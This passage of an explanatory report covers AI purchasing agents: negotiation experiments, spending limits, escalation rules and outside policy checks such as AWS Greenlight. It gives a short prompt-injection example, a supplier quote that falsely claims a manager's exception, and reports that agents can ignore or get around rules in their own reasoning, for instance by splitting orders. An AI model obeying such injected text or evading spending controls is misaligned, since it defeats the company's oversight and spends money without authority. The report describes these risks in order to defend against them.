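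Warmth may help less in tail spend than it did in the competition. Curhan cautions that a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is rude, and many small suppliers have poor alternatives to a customer like Walmart. Each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so the results can't show whether an agent that presses a supplier hard in March gets a worse quote in June.

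Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept people's instructions the same and varied the model. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees gave Claude agents $100 each to buy and sell personal belongings, and nobody approved the individual deals. The company ran four versions of the market, one whose trades people carried out and three for comparison. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the first. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest.

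For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. The buyer's 12% difference is far more than the 1.5% to 3% that Walmart reported saving. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary purchasing, because used belongings lack the clear market price of a bearing sold from a catalogue.

The participants with the weaker model didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant an even deal, against 4.05 for deals made by Opus. A purchasing manager who reads an agent's contracts and finds them reasonable may be missing a steady loss. Comparing the prices with outside quotes would be a better check. One agent also bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, a mistake that no price comparison would catch.

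Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that buying the strongest model isn't enough. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had information about the likely demand for a product that the seller lacked, and the two bargained over quantity and payment. Stronger models did create more value and make fewer serious errors. The weakest group accepted contracts on which one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

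The split of value between buyer and seller depended more on which provider's model each side used. When both sides used models from the same provider, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other providers' models, the strongest Qwen model got only 27% of the value as a seller. So an agent that seems fair when a company tests it against a copy of itself may do badly against a supplier's agent.

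The instructions mattered even more, in particular how costly they told the agent delay would be. Economists have a standard account of why. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. If the buyer keeps a fraction *b* of the value after each round, the seller keeps *s*, and the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share is

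(1 − *s*) / (1 − *b* × *s*)

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for the buyer and 10% for the seller, the buyer gets 69% of the value. If the rates are swapped, the buyer gets 34%. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the agents divided the value. A company can instruct its agent to act more patient than the company is, although the best setting varied with the model and with whether the agent was buying or selling.

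This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The results probably differ because the employees' instructions were mostly about tone, whereas Liang and Xu changed the numbers the agents reasoned with. Project Deal was also small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. On this evidence, a company should work on the agent's targets and deadlines before its tone. It should also have ordinary software reject any contract that loses money, which costs little and would have prevented the weak models' worst errors.

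### What a small price can hide

A small purchase, like the cheap seals in the pump order, can do damage out of proportion to its price. A $40 monthly subscription, for example, could give an unknown firm access to customer records. Dishonest suppliers also benefit from keeping prices low, because buyers give small purchases little attention.

Good bargaining does not protect an agent from fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, with about a quarter of the suppliers turning fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made only a middling profit. A company that judges its agent by savings alone could easily choose one that is bad at spotting fraudulent suppliers.

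Herold and colleagues found no significant difference in chatbots' results between non-critical items and bottleneck items, which are hard to replace because few suppliers make them. They think this suggests chatbots can be useful for both. But their experiments measured the deal and the supplier's attitude, not the risk that supply stops, which is the main danger with a bottleneck item.

Walmart's pilot dealt with much of this by using approved suppliers and goods it doesn't resell. Its results are therefore reassuring for companies that want an agent to negotiate with known firms, but of little use to those that want it to find new ones. Leaving tail spend alone isn't safe either, because nobody was checking many of these contracts before. Software can also help check suppliers. Revilla and Saenz describe how IDEXX Laboratories used AI to work out which of its more than 70 global suppliers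 were vulnerable to sanctions on Russia.

### The cost to small suppliers

Longer payment terms can cost a supplier more than the buyer gains. If the bottling plant pays 30 days later, it gains about $150 a year at 6% interest, while a supplier that borrows at 15% loses about $370. A buyer with strong bargaining power can still get such terms, and its agent will record a saving even though the two firms together are worse off. The supplier may later raise its prices to recover the loss, or stop selling to the plant.

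A small increase in the risk of losing a supplier can cancel the savings from a negotiation. If replacing the supplier would cost a plant $20,000 in testing and delays, a negotiation that saves $800 but raises the chance of losing the supplier by four percentage points has no expected benefit. Companies' published savings figures don't include this cost, but a teaching case on Pactum from Thunderbird, a business school at Arizona State University, mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

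Suppliers may prefer an automated negotiation to their previous standard contract. In Walmart's pilot, they liked being able to make a counteroffer and having time to think about it. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign on payment terms preferred its software to a human negotiator. Data on whether those suppliers were still selling to Walmart two years later, and at what price, would be more convincing, but none of the published accounts includes it.

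Frequent purchases spread the set-up cost, but a company shouldn't assume that an agent will improve just by making more of them. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. But in a larger test, Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 reorders, in which a model went back to an honest supplier for something it had already bought there. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that prices fell as the year went on.

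### Why large contracts are different

Agents are harder to justify for contracts large enough to have a dedicated buyer. Suppose a team spends 400 hours negotiating a $10 million contract, at a cost of $30,000. Replacing the team saves at most 0.3% of the contract's value, but if the agent's terms are one percentage point worse, the company loses $100,000. The agent therefore has to match experienced people who know the supplier, whereas in tail spend it only has to improve on purchases that nobody negotiates.

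Walmart's success also came partly from its bargaining power. A small supplier has strong reasons to accept a modest request from such a large customer, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. The maker of a specialized bottling line has much less reason to give way to one plant's agent. The contract would also cover installation, spare parts, performance guarantees and liability as well as price and payment dates, so the plant would find it harder to write down in advance every concession it would accept.

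Companies can use AI on these contracts without giving it authority to sign. Bain & Company's *The Rise of Autonomous Intelligent Procurement* describes an agricultural company that used an AI tool on a large capital project to produce a target price and a negotiation script, with savings of 3% to 5%. This is a consultancy's account of one project, and the tool recommended a strategy, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with authority to sign. Even an enthusiastic interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) acknowledges that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment.

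## How are spending limits and escalation rules written for an agent?

A company that lets an agent buy without sign-off has to write down many limits that it can leave unsaid with an employee. A bottling plant, for example, might let its maintenance supervisor approve purchases up to $5,000. The supervisor knows that this means parts for the plant's own machines, from firms the plant deals with, at a pace that wouldn't alarm the accounts department. For an agent, the company has to write each of these limits as a rule that software can check.

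### From one line to a full rule

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of spending limits and escalation rules. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues are executives at ChainIT, which sells authorization software, and their paper describes a design but reports no trial. In the example, a fictional firm's finance director may approve payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. The firm's policy also lets the director give a purchasing agent narrower authority. The agent may pay only approved cloud vendors, in US dollars, up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month, and may not pass this authority on. It can prepare larger payments or payments to new vendors, but people have to approve them.

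The rule below keeps both dollar limits for the pump parts agent and adds a daily limit, an hourly cap and a clause for adding orders together.

| Clause | Rule for the pump parts agent | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Bearings, filters and seals on the maintenance list; an engineer approves food-contact seals | The agent buys things the plant never meant it to buy |
| Suppliers | Six named firms, paid only at the bank accounts on file | A fraudster poses as a supplier |
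| Per-order limit | $5,000, counting everything the order commits the plant to pay | One large mistake |
| Cumulative limit | $10,000 in any 24 hours and $25,000 in any 30 days | Many small mistakes |
| Rate limit | Ten orders an hour | A fault repeats faster than anyone can notice |
| Adding up | Orders within 30 days count as one if they share a supplier or an item | Order splitting |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or any change of model if that comes first | Authority outlasts the evidence that justified it |
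| Owner | The maintenance manager, with a named deputy | Nobody answers questions or stops the agent |
| No delegation | The agent may not let another agent use this authority | Copies of the agent multiply the limit |

The cumulative limit restricts spending the most. Under a per-order limit alone, a fast agent could commit $200,000 an hour. The cumulative limit caps that at $10,000 a day, although the agent could reach the cap in its first two orders. Wang (2026) concedes that *AESP*, an open-source protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, has the same weakness, since a burst of payments can use up the whole day's budget within seconds.

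The hourly cap matters for cheap items. Without it, an agent stuck in a loop could order a $12 filter 416 times overnight while staying within every dollar limit. A cap of ten orders an hour would limit it to 150 orders in the fifteen hours before the day shift arrived.

How much a limit allows depends on how the company counts spending. If the $25,000 limit ran by calendar month, the agent could spend it in the last days of January and again in the first days of February, so the table uses "any 30 days". A pump-monitoring service at $400 a month is well under a $5,000 limit, but a three-year contract at that price commits the plant to $14,400. Wang's protocol keeps a separate limit for each currency and never adds them together, so an agent with limits of $25,000 and €25,000 can spend both.

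The owner needs to be able to stop the agent at once, but widening its authority should be harder. In Wang's protocol, raising a budget or deleting the whole list of approved payees requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding one payee requires only an ordinary confirmation. A company should probably treat a new payee as seriously as a bigger budget, because a fraudster who gets one account onto the list can then collect payments that satisfy every other rule.

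### When two rules apply

Companies will often want more than one rule for the same agent, such as an everyday rule and an emergency rule. The designs differ on what happens when both apply. Under Wang's protocol, a purchase goes through if any active rule permits it. This makes it easy to write a separate limit for each supplier, but only the loosest rule limits the agent. If the plant adds an emergency rule allowing purchases of up to $20,000 from any supplier and forgets to switch it off, the $5,000 rule no longer has any effect. Blackburn and colleagues instead require a purchase to satisfy every constraint at once, which is safer for a company whose rules come from several departments.

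A broad rule can make a spending limit pointless. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) adds layered rules to Flowr, a system of agents that forecasts demand and orders stock for supermarket chains. One rule requires human approval for orders above $10,000. But a higher-ranking rule requires human confirmation of every irreversible action, including purchase orders. Read literally, that rule covers even a $50 order, so the $10,000 threshold doesn't change whether a person must review an order. The paper's demonstration couldn't expose the conflict because it used a $45,000 order, which went to a manager as both rules require. Running a few small, ordinary orders through the full set of rules would expose it.

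### Ten orders of $4,900

A $5,000 per-order limit allows ten orders of $4,900, which together commit $49,000. This can happen without any attempt to evade the limit, such as when the agent orders for each pump separately or splits up an order that the system rejected as too large.

The 30-day limit of $25,000 stops the sixth of these orders, but by then the plant has spent $24,500 with one supplier, an amount that the chief financial officer should have approved. The company can prevent this by adding up related orders before comparing them with the approval threshold. The first order then goes out without approval. The second brings the supplier's total to $9,800, so it goes to the plant director. A third would bring the total to $14,700 and go to the chief financial officer.

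The plant has to total orders by both supplier and item. Ten orders for the same bearing from ten firms show up only in the total by item. If a pump is bought as a motor, a housing and a set of seals, the total by supplier will show it, provided one firm sells all three. Neither total shows the full purchase when the parts come from different firms, so large repairs also need a total by machine or project. The period matters just as much, because with a seven-day window, orders spaced eight days apart all pass, and four of them commit $19,600 in a month.

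Adding orders together also catches legitimate reorders. If the plant buys $400 of filters from one supplier twenty times a month, the thirteenth order takes the total past the $5,000 threshold. To avoid this, a person at the plant can approve the whole arrangement once, for example up to $9,000 a month for listed filters at contract prices, and those orders then count against that ceiling instead.

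Existing products differ in how they handle orders split to stay under a spending limit. Amazon Business, Amazon's store for companies, announced a monitoring tool in November 2025 that detects repeated orders and transactions structured to bypass approval thresholds. According to Digital Commerce 360, the tool sends alerts but does not lock purchasing. An alert may be enough when an employee splits orders over a month, but an agent can place all the orders before anyone reads it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the spending controls on Cloudflare's new wallets for agents apply to single payments, not sequences of them. A company using such a wallet has to add up the payments in its own software.

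### Two orders at the same moment

A cumulative limit can fail even when every order is checked against it. Suppose $5,000 of the month's budget remains and the agent sends two $4,000 orders at the same instant. If the system checks the balance for the second order before it has recorded the first, it approves both. The agent has then committed $8,000, which is $3,000 over budget. Twenty such orders sent at once could commit $80,000 in the same way.

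Blackburn and colleagues use these numbers to explain reservation, in which the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first order reserves $4,000 and leaves $1,000, so the system refuses the second. Wang's protocol uses the same method for its daily, weekly and monthly limits.

Deciding when to release the reserved money is harder. If the supplier's website times out after the agent sends an order, the order may or may not have gone through. If the agent releases the reservation and tries again, the plant could buy the parts twice. Blackburn and colleagues treat the result as unknown until the system has checked with the payment network. Wang keeps the money reserved once a signed payment has left the system, since the agent could still submit it. For purchases on credit, the plant should reserve the money when the agent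 orders, not when the bill falls due. A limit that counts only payments would let the agent order for 30 days before the first invoice reduced the balance.

Reserving money for an order awaiting approval leaves the agent less to spend on other purchases. If a $4,000 order waits two days for approval while $5,000 remains, the agent has only $1,000 for routine parts during those two days. A deadline on each approval request limits how long the money is held, because the system can release it when the request lapses.

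### Limits on sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents, such as one that buys bearings and another that buys seals. If the purchasing agent has a limit of $25,000 a month and gives each of five sub-agents the same limit, the six can spend $150,000 a month. The simplest solution is to ban delegation, as the plant's rule does. A company that wants sub-agents has to make them share one budget.

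Wang's protocol takes each sub-agent's limit out of whatever the parent has left. If the parent has $25,000 and a new sub-agent gets $10,000, the parent keeps $15,000 for itself and any other sub-agents. Each purchase by the sub-agent also counts against the parent's budget, so the parent and its sub-agents together can never spend more than $25,000. The chain can be up to five levels deep by default, and the top agent's limit caps total spending at any depth.

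The human owner must sign for every new sub-agent, and a sub-agent can do only what its parent is allowed to do. A parent can't approve a sub-agent's requests, since that would let one piece of software approve another's purchases. Each request goes to the owner with a list of the agents above the one that made it.

A shared budget doesn't prevent agents from splitting a large purchase into smaller orders. Five sub-agents could each place a $4,900 order with the same supplier and commit $24,500 while staying within that budget. The totals by supplier and item therefore have to cover all the agents together, and preferably every agent and employee in the company.

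### When the agent must stop and ask

Bandara and colleagues have an agent escalate when a rule prohibits the action outright, when nobody could undo it, or when the agent is uncertain whether the rules allow it. A company has to turn these into tests. At the plant they might be as follows:

| Trigger | Test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The order, or the total it belongs to, exceeds $5,000 | Whoever has authority over the total decides |
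| New supplier | The firm or its bank account is not on the list | Purchasing checks the firm first |
| Conflicting data | Stock records and parts used differ by over 20%, or the price is 15% above the last one | The order waits for a recount or a corrected quote |
| Low confidence | The part number doesn't match the machine's manual | An engineer chooses the part |

The last test relies on something a person can check rather than on the agent's stated confidence, because the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested usually overestimated their own accuracy. Some triggers should apply only temporarily. During a supply disruption, for example, Flowr's rules send every change of supplier to a person, whatever the order is worth.

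Approval is the right response to only some of these. If the stock count is wrong, a director's approval won't correct it, so the order should wait until someone has counted the bearings. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, a supplier whose name resembles one on a sanctions list has its payment held while someone investigates. If the match is real, the payment stops, and no approver can release it. The design also requires approvers to have their own authority over the purchase, so a supervisor with a $5,000 limit can't approve a $9,800 order just because the agent sent it to them.

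An approval request should give the approver enough information to decide without opening other systems. Bandara and colleagues include the intended action, the rule that triggered the request and the agent's reasoning. Blackburn and colleagues add the evidence, any warnings and the role in which the person is approving. For the plant, the request might show a $3,800 order to a supplier that has already received $4,900 this month, along with the stock count, the quote and the $8,700 total that triggered the request. Putting the evidence first helps the approver look at the quote before reading the agent's argument for it.

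An approval should cover only the exact order approved. If anyone changes the supplier's bank account afterwards, which is a common form of invoice fraud, Blackburn and colleagues' system cancels the approval and restarts the approval process. Approving one large order also does not raise the agent's limit for the next.

Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody replies. Under Wang's protocol, a request fails after 30 minutes by default. At the plant, a request sent at 2 a.m. would lapse before the day shift saw it. It would be more realistic to give the first approver four working hours to reply, then a deputy another four. If neither answers, the agent should not buy, since otherwise a dishonest supplier could avoid review by sending its quote before a holiday weekend. The agent also must not resubmit the order in smaller pieces.

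Clemson University lets small invoices go through unless the buyer objects within five days. Much less can go wrong when silence counts as approval here, because the invoices already match an order the university has placed.

Refusing by default can also be expensive. If a broken pump stops a line that earns $2,000 an hour, eight hours without a reply costs $16,000, over a $3,800 order. The plant can prepare for this by authorizing the agent to buy one set of replacement parts for a stopped line, from a listed supplier and within the $5,000 limit, even if the supplier's monthly total would normally require approval. This is better than treating silence as consent, because the permission is narrow and someone had time to think before approving it.

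### A threshold the approvers can keep up with

A low approval threshold can send managers more requests than they have time to read, even though it looks cautious. At a larger company, agents might place 400 orders a day. If two managers each spend two hours a day on approvals and a proper review takes six minutes, together they can handle 40 requests a day.

| Approval threshold | Share of orders above it | Requests a day | Review time needed |
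|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 60% | 240 | 24 hours |
| $1,000 | 20% | 80 | 8 hours |
| $5,000 | 4% | 16 | 1.6 hours |

With a $250 limit, the managers either give each order one minute and mostly just click a button, or let 200 requests a day lapse, so the agents can't do their job. At $1,000, they have only half the time they need. At $5,000, they can review the large orders properly and have time for 24 other requests.

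The other triggers soon use up that spare capacity. If 5% of orders involve a new supplier or conflicting data, and none of those orders exceeds $5,000, they add 20 requests and bring the total to 36. A day with 20% more orders would produce 43 requests, more than the managers can read.

The cost formula for setting a threshold assumes that reviewers have enough time. If the formula gives a threshold of $1,000 but managers only have time to review orders above $5,000, the company can pay for more reviewing time or have the agents place fewer orders. It can also raise the threshold to $5,000, but it would then be accepting losses that it had calculated were worth preventing.

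An attacker can deliberately overload the owner with approval requests. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves 36 seconds for each, and notes that the protocol does not yet limit how fast requests arrive. A company can add its own cap, such as suspending any agent with more than ten requests waiting. A sudden pile of requests from one agent is a sign that something is wrong with it, so the owner should investigate before approving any of them.

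### Buying software on AWS Marketplace

In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began letting AI agents make purchases on its marketplace for software and services. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that a company can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. The company can send every purchase to a person or let agents buy a whole category of products on their own. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president who runs the marketplace, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting these guardrails.

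Yanchyshyn gives the example of an agent building a website that needs a sign-in service. The agent could pick one, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month to get a prototype working. Previously, it might have had to wait for approval. This is a sensible place to start because the company can drop the service after a month, though the choice is harder to reverse once customers' logins depend on the service.

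*AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) describes two ways to buy, which differ in what they leave to people. In the first, a checkout assistant takes the buyer through pricing and purchase in conversation, and a human confirms the purchase. In the terms used earlier, that agent acts after approval. In the second, agents that a company builds itself can buy selected software, data and content over x402, a payment protocol for agents. Sellers have to register with AWS first. The charges go on the company's existing AWS bill, and the purchases go through the budgets and controls that its finance team already uses.

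On this second route, the agent pays within a session that has a maximum spend and an expiry time, as The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains. AWS's documentation page *Create a payment session* gives an example of $100 over 60 minutes and treats the spending limit as optional. Once the session reaches either limit, AWS denies further payments. The spending limit applies only to each session, so if the company's software opens a new $100 session every hour, the agent can spend $2,400 a day. The company also needs a cumulative limit across sessions, and totals by supplier.

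Agents can also agree to a maximum price for services that charge by use. The final bill may be lower, but the company should reserve the maximum. If five such purchases each have a ceiling of $500, it should set aside $2,500 even if it expects to pay $600 in total.

A company can require a purchase order number for marketplace subscriptions, an option that AWS (2025) introduced for administrators. Whether this involves a person in the purchase depends on who issues the numbers. Since May 2026, software has been able to accept offers and update purchase orders through the same interface, according to AWS (2026). If one agent can do both, the requirement creates a record but not an independent check. Segregation of duties calls for a person, or at least a separate system, to issue the purchase order.

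Even when an agent has permission to buy software, Shao notes that the company's IT team may still need to check how the vendor handles its data. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Drata, one of two compliance firms working with AWS, says that a review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that the agent it sells cuts the work from weeks to minutes. The agent quotes the vendor's documents to support each conclusion so that a reviewer can check it, but those documents contain only what the vendor wrote about itself or had an auditor write.

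People will probably keep handling large deals for longer. An executive at Vanta, the other compliance firm, told Shao they expect agents to make more small, frequent purchases alone, but expect people to always be involved in deals of $1 million or more. AWS does not impose such a ceiling, so a company that wants one has to write it into its own rules.

Subscriptions are another problem for those rules because they can outlast the agent's authority to buy them. If that authority expires in March, a sign-in service the agent bought in February may keep billing until someone cancels it. The owner therefore needs a list of everything the agent has signed up for, with renewal dates, before the authority expires.

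## What stops an agent from exceeding its authority?

A company can put a spending limit in the agent's instructions or have separate software check each order before it goes out. Instructions are quick to write, but they work only if the model reads them correctly and follows them every time. A separate check works even when the model gets the limit wrong, as long as the agent has no other way to send the order.

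### Why instructions aren't enough

Suppose a bottling plant tells its agent never to spend more than $5,000 on an order. The agent might apply the limit to each line of a $9,000 order, or leave out freight when calculating the total. It also reads suppliers' quotes, which a language model receives as text, just as it receives instructions. If a quote includes a sentence claiming that the maintenance manager has approved an exception, the agent may treat the exception as real.

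Pochampally's tests showed that models usually follow clear rules. But if an agent places forty orders an hour and one in ten raises a question covered by the rules, even a 3% error rate on those questions produces about one mistake per eight-hour shift.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in December 2026 that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is nearer 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the whole job, which is too pessimistic for purchasing, where one wrong order for filters doesn't spoil the other 999. Garman was also introducing a product that enforces rules from outside the agent.

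AWS argues that agents ignore or find ways around rules inside their own reasoning, according to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). An outside check can use the named fields in an agent's tool request, such as the supplier and the amount, without interpreting prose. The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that logic handles this kind of input very well. For example, a check with a $5,000 limit would reject a $5,400 purchase even if a quote included a claimed exception.

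The company should still tell the agent its limits so that it wastes less time on orders the check would reject. Instructions can also cover conditions that no field records, such as buying parts only if the pump needs them.

### One order through the check

Suppose the agent is to buy $3,800 worth of bearings, but the plant has not given it a login to the supplier's website. The agent submits a request listing the supplier, the parts, the price and the bank account to pay. A policy check, a program the plant runs separately from the agent, compares the request with the plant's rules and the check's own record of past orders. If the order passes, the check reserves the money, and a gateway, the program that has the login, sends the order.

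Under the plant's rules, similar requests could have quite different results:

| Request | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $3,800 of bearings | A listed supplier with no other recent orders, and $16,000 left for the month | Allowed, leaving $12,200 |
| The same bearings | The supplier has already received $4,900 this month | Escalated to the plant director |
| The same bearings | The bank account is not the one on file | Escalated to purchasing |
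| The same bearings | Only $2,000 is left for the month | Refused |
| A $3,800 pallet truck | The item is not on the maintenance list | Refused |

The check then logs the result. Bucci and Lu want these records to include the authority the agent claimed and the conditions on it, as well as the action. Otherwise an auditor can see that the plant bought bearings but can't tell whether the rules in force that day allowed it. The plant should log refusals too, since a run of them may be the first sign of a fault or an attack.

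Bucci and Lu recommend checking the agent's authority when it acts. If the maintenance manager withdraws that authority at 10:00, a system that checks only at login will keep accepting orders from a session that began at 8:00. They acknowledge that a manager may still withdraw authority just as an order goes out, so the company has to decide in advance whether such orders stand. If the check can't run, for example because the network is down, they want the system to refuse the order. The plant then needs someone who can order urgent parts by hand.

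Bucci and Lu also warn that configuring a policy in a system doesn't guarantee the system will enforce it. If the agent still has a supplier login from an earlier trial, it can order directly and bypass the check. Deleting old logins is therefore as important as writing the rules.

### Credentials and cards with limits

A short-lived credential is a digital pass that works for one task and soon expires. Once the pump order clears the check, the gateway could obtain a pass to place one order with one supplier in the next ten minutes. Unlike a login, which works until someone cancels it, the pass would be useless to anyone who stole it an hour later.

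*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives an example of the danger of long-lived access. A shopper asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The shopper approved access to the retailer weeks earlier, so the agent can present a valid token, a piece of data that the retailer accepts as proof of permission. The token allows checkout, so the retailer completes the sale. The retailer cannot see the instruction not to buy, which stayed with the AI provider. A token that allowed only searching would have prevented the purchase.

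A virtual card applies the same idea to payment. The card issuer creates a separate card number for one supplier or purchase, with its own cap and expiry date. If the plant sets the cap at $3,800, the issuer declines a charge of $4,300 even if the agent agreed to pay it. The cap has to allow for tax and freight, or the issuer will decline legitimate orders. An issuer usually sees the seller and the total but not the items, so the same card could pay for bearings or a pallet truck. The card is a good backup for the check on amounts, but the plant still has to check what the agent buys.

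Mastercard offers Agent Pay, for agents that buy within a set budget, and Agent Pay for Machines, for autonomous systems that deal with each other within set limits. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh interviewed Ed McLaughlin, the company's president and chief technology officer. McLaughlin said the key is knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and that a person can still refuse a purchase. For a company with many agents, knowing which one made a purchase may be more useful than the chance to refuse it, because refusal requires someone to look at each purchase in time, and busy managers often can't.

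### Workflows that the agent can't reorder

A company may care as much about the order of the steps in a refund as about the amount. In November 2026, AWS let agents use Step Functions, its service for running multi-step business processes. *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026) describes how a refund would work. The agent starts the company's existing refund process by entering the order number and the customer's reason. The process then checks the customer's eligibility, gets a manager's approval and pays the refund. The agent can't skip or rearrange these steps. The company can also stop it from starting other workflows, and a log shows what the agent started and which step failed.

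A workflow that requires a manager's approval limits the damage a persuasive customer can do. Even if the customer convinces the agent that the manager has already agreed, the workflow still sends the request to the manager.

But the agent still chooses what to enter. If it enters the wrong order number, the company may follow its checks correctly and still refund the wrong person. The eligibility check is also weak if it relies on the reason the agent enters, because a customer can give a reason that qualifies. The check should look up the delivery record and any earlier refunds directly.

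A fixed workflow also can't handle situations nobody foresaw, and companies often want an agent to handle exactly those. A workflow therefore works best for steps that need no judgment, such as the payout, with the agent deciding when to start it.

### Checking every sequence with Greenlight

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that may both add firms to the list of approved suppliers and pay approved suppliers can pay any firm. Tests can easily miss such combinations because, with ten tools, there are a million possible sequences of six actions.

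AWS has released a preview of Greenlight, a service announced in December 2026 that is meant to find these combinations. It uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to determine whether a rule holds in every case without testing each one. AWS has used the technique for more than a decade, for instance to check whether a customer's stored files are open to the internet.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how a company sets up Greenlight, which blocks every tool and network destination until the company allows it. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, business data and logs of past actions, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. The approved rules then run outside the agent, which can't change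 them.

Dickson told CBINEWS that an earlier AWS product and a Microsoft toolkit released in April already enforce rules outside the agent. Greenlight adds the search through sequences, along with rules that depend on what has already happened in a task. The plant could use such a rule to block payment until someone has recorded the delivery.

Garman says the logic proves that an agent can't break a specified rule. The proof depends on several assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS with documenting carefully. The proof assumes that tools report correctly, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to another spelling. The permissions check covers only the gateway that the company names, so an agent that can reach a second gateway may get around the rules.

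Turning a company's policy into rules is probably harder than enforcing those rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, points out that software can enforce a cap on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Many exceptions are unwritten and known only to long-serving employees. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers need their help with this work. Dickson thinks mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. If the plant has overpaid one supplier for years, a model that drafts rules from past orders may treat the high price as normal.

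There is little evidence so far of how Greenlight performs in practice. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics plan to use it, and support for systems of several agents is planned but not yet available. Dickson advises companies to run new rules first in a mode that only logs what they would block, and to keep a person involved in irreversible actions until they trust the rules. Both precautions seem sensible for any policy check, including a much simpler one.

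### What a signed mandate proves

A supplier can't see the plant's policy check, so it needs other evidence that the agent may buy. A mandate can provide it. This is a recorded and usually digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy, for whom, and within which limits. The signer creates the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that the text hasn't changed since.

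Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, applies this idea to payments. If someone later disputes a transaction, its records can show what information each participant received. In Fortune, Luitel describes what a full system of this kind would need. The AI provider would sign a record linking the customer's account, the agent and the task. It would also turn the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase. The customer would approve those limits before the agent starts. The retailer and the payment service could verify the signature, and the system would check each action before it happened. The system would also link the records of all the companies involved and make later changes to them detectable.

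A mandate for the pump agent might name the plant's account, the six approved suppliers and the $5,000 limit. If the plant later denied authorizing a $3,800 order, the supplier could produce the signed record. If someone had changed the limit to $50,000, the signature would no longer match.

Luitel objected in August 2026 that accurate records may still not settle whether the customer wanted the purchase. In the shirt example, the retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the AI provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but nothing in those records links the charge to the task. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require some agents to keep records in real time, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the different companies' systems.

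A mandate tied to the task would settle the shirt dispute, because the record would show that a purchase wasn't allowed. It helps less when the request is vague. If a manager asks an agent to get the plant ready for its spring overhaul, that could mean collecting quotes or ordering parts. The mandate shows which meaning the manager approved, but a manager who approves twenty mandates a day may not have read it closely. A later section covers who pays for an unwanted purchase.

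### Bad orders within the limits

None of these controls stops an unwise order that follows every rule. Umoh's example is an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. At the plant, the agent might order ten $400 sets of bearings for a pump that needs one. The supplier is on the list, the price matches the contract, and the $4,000 total is under the limit. A rule that compares orders with the stock count would catch this only if the count was right.

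The other checks also depend on data that somebody maintains. If a clerk enters $1,250 as the contract price of a $125 seal kit, the price check will accept the inflated price. The payee check will likewise accept a fraudster's bank account once someone has put it on file. The company should guard its price list as carefully as its list of payees, and the agent should not be able to edit either.

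The cumulative limit at least caps what the plant can lose through the agent's bad orders.

### When an attacker takes over

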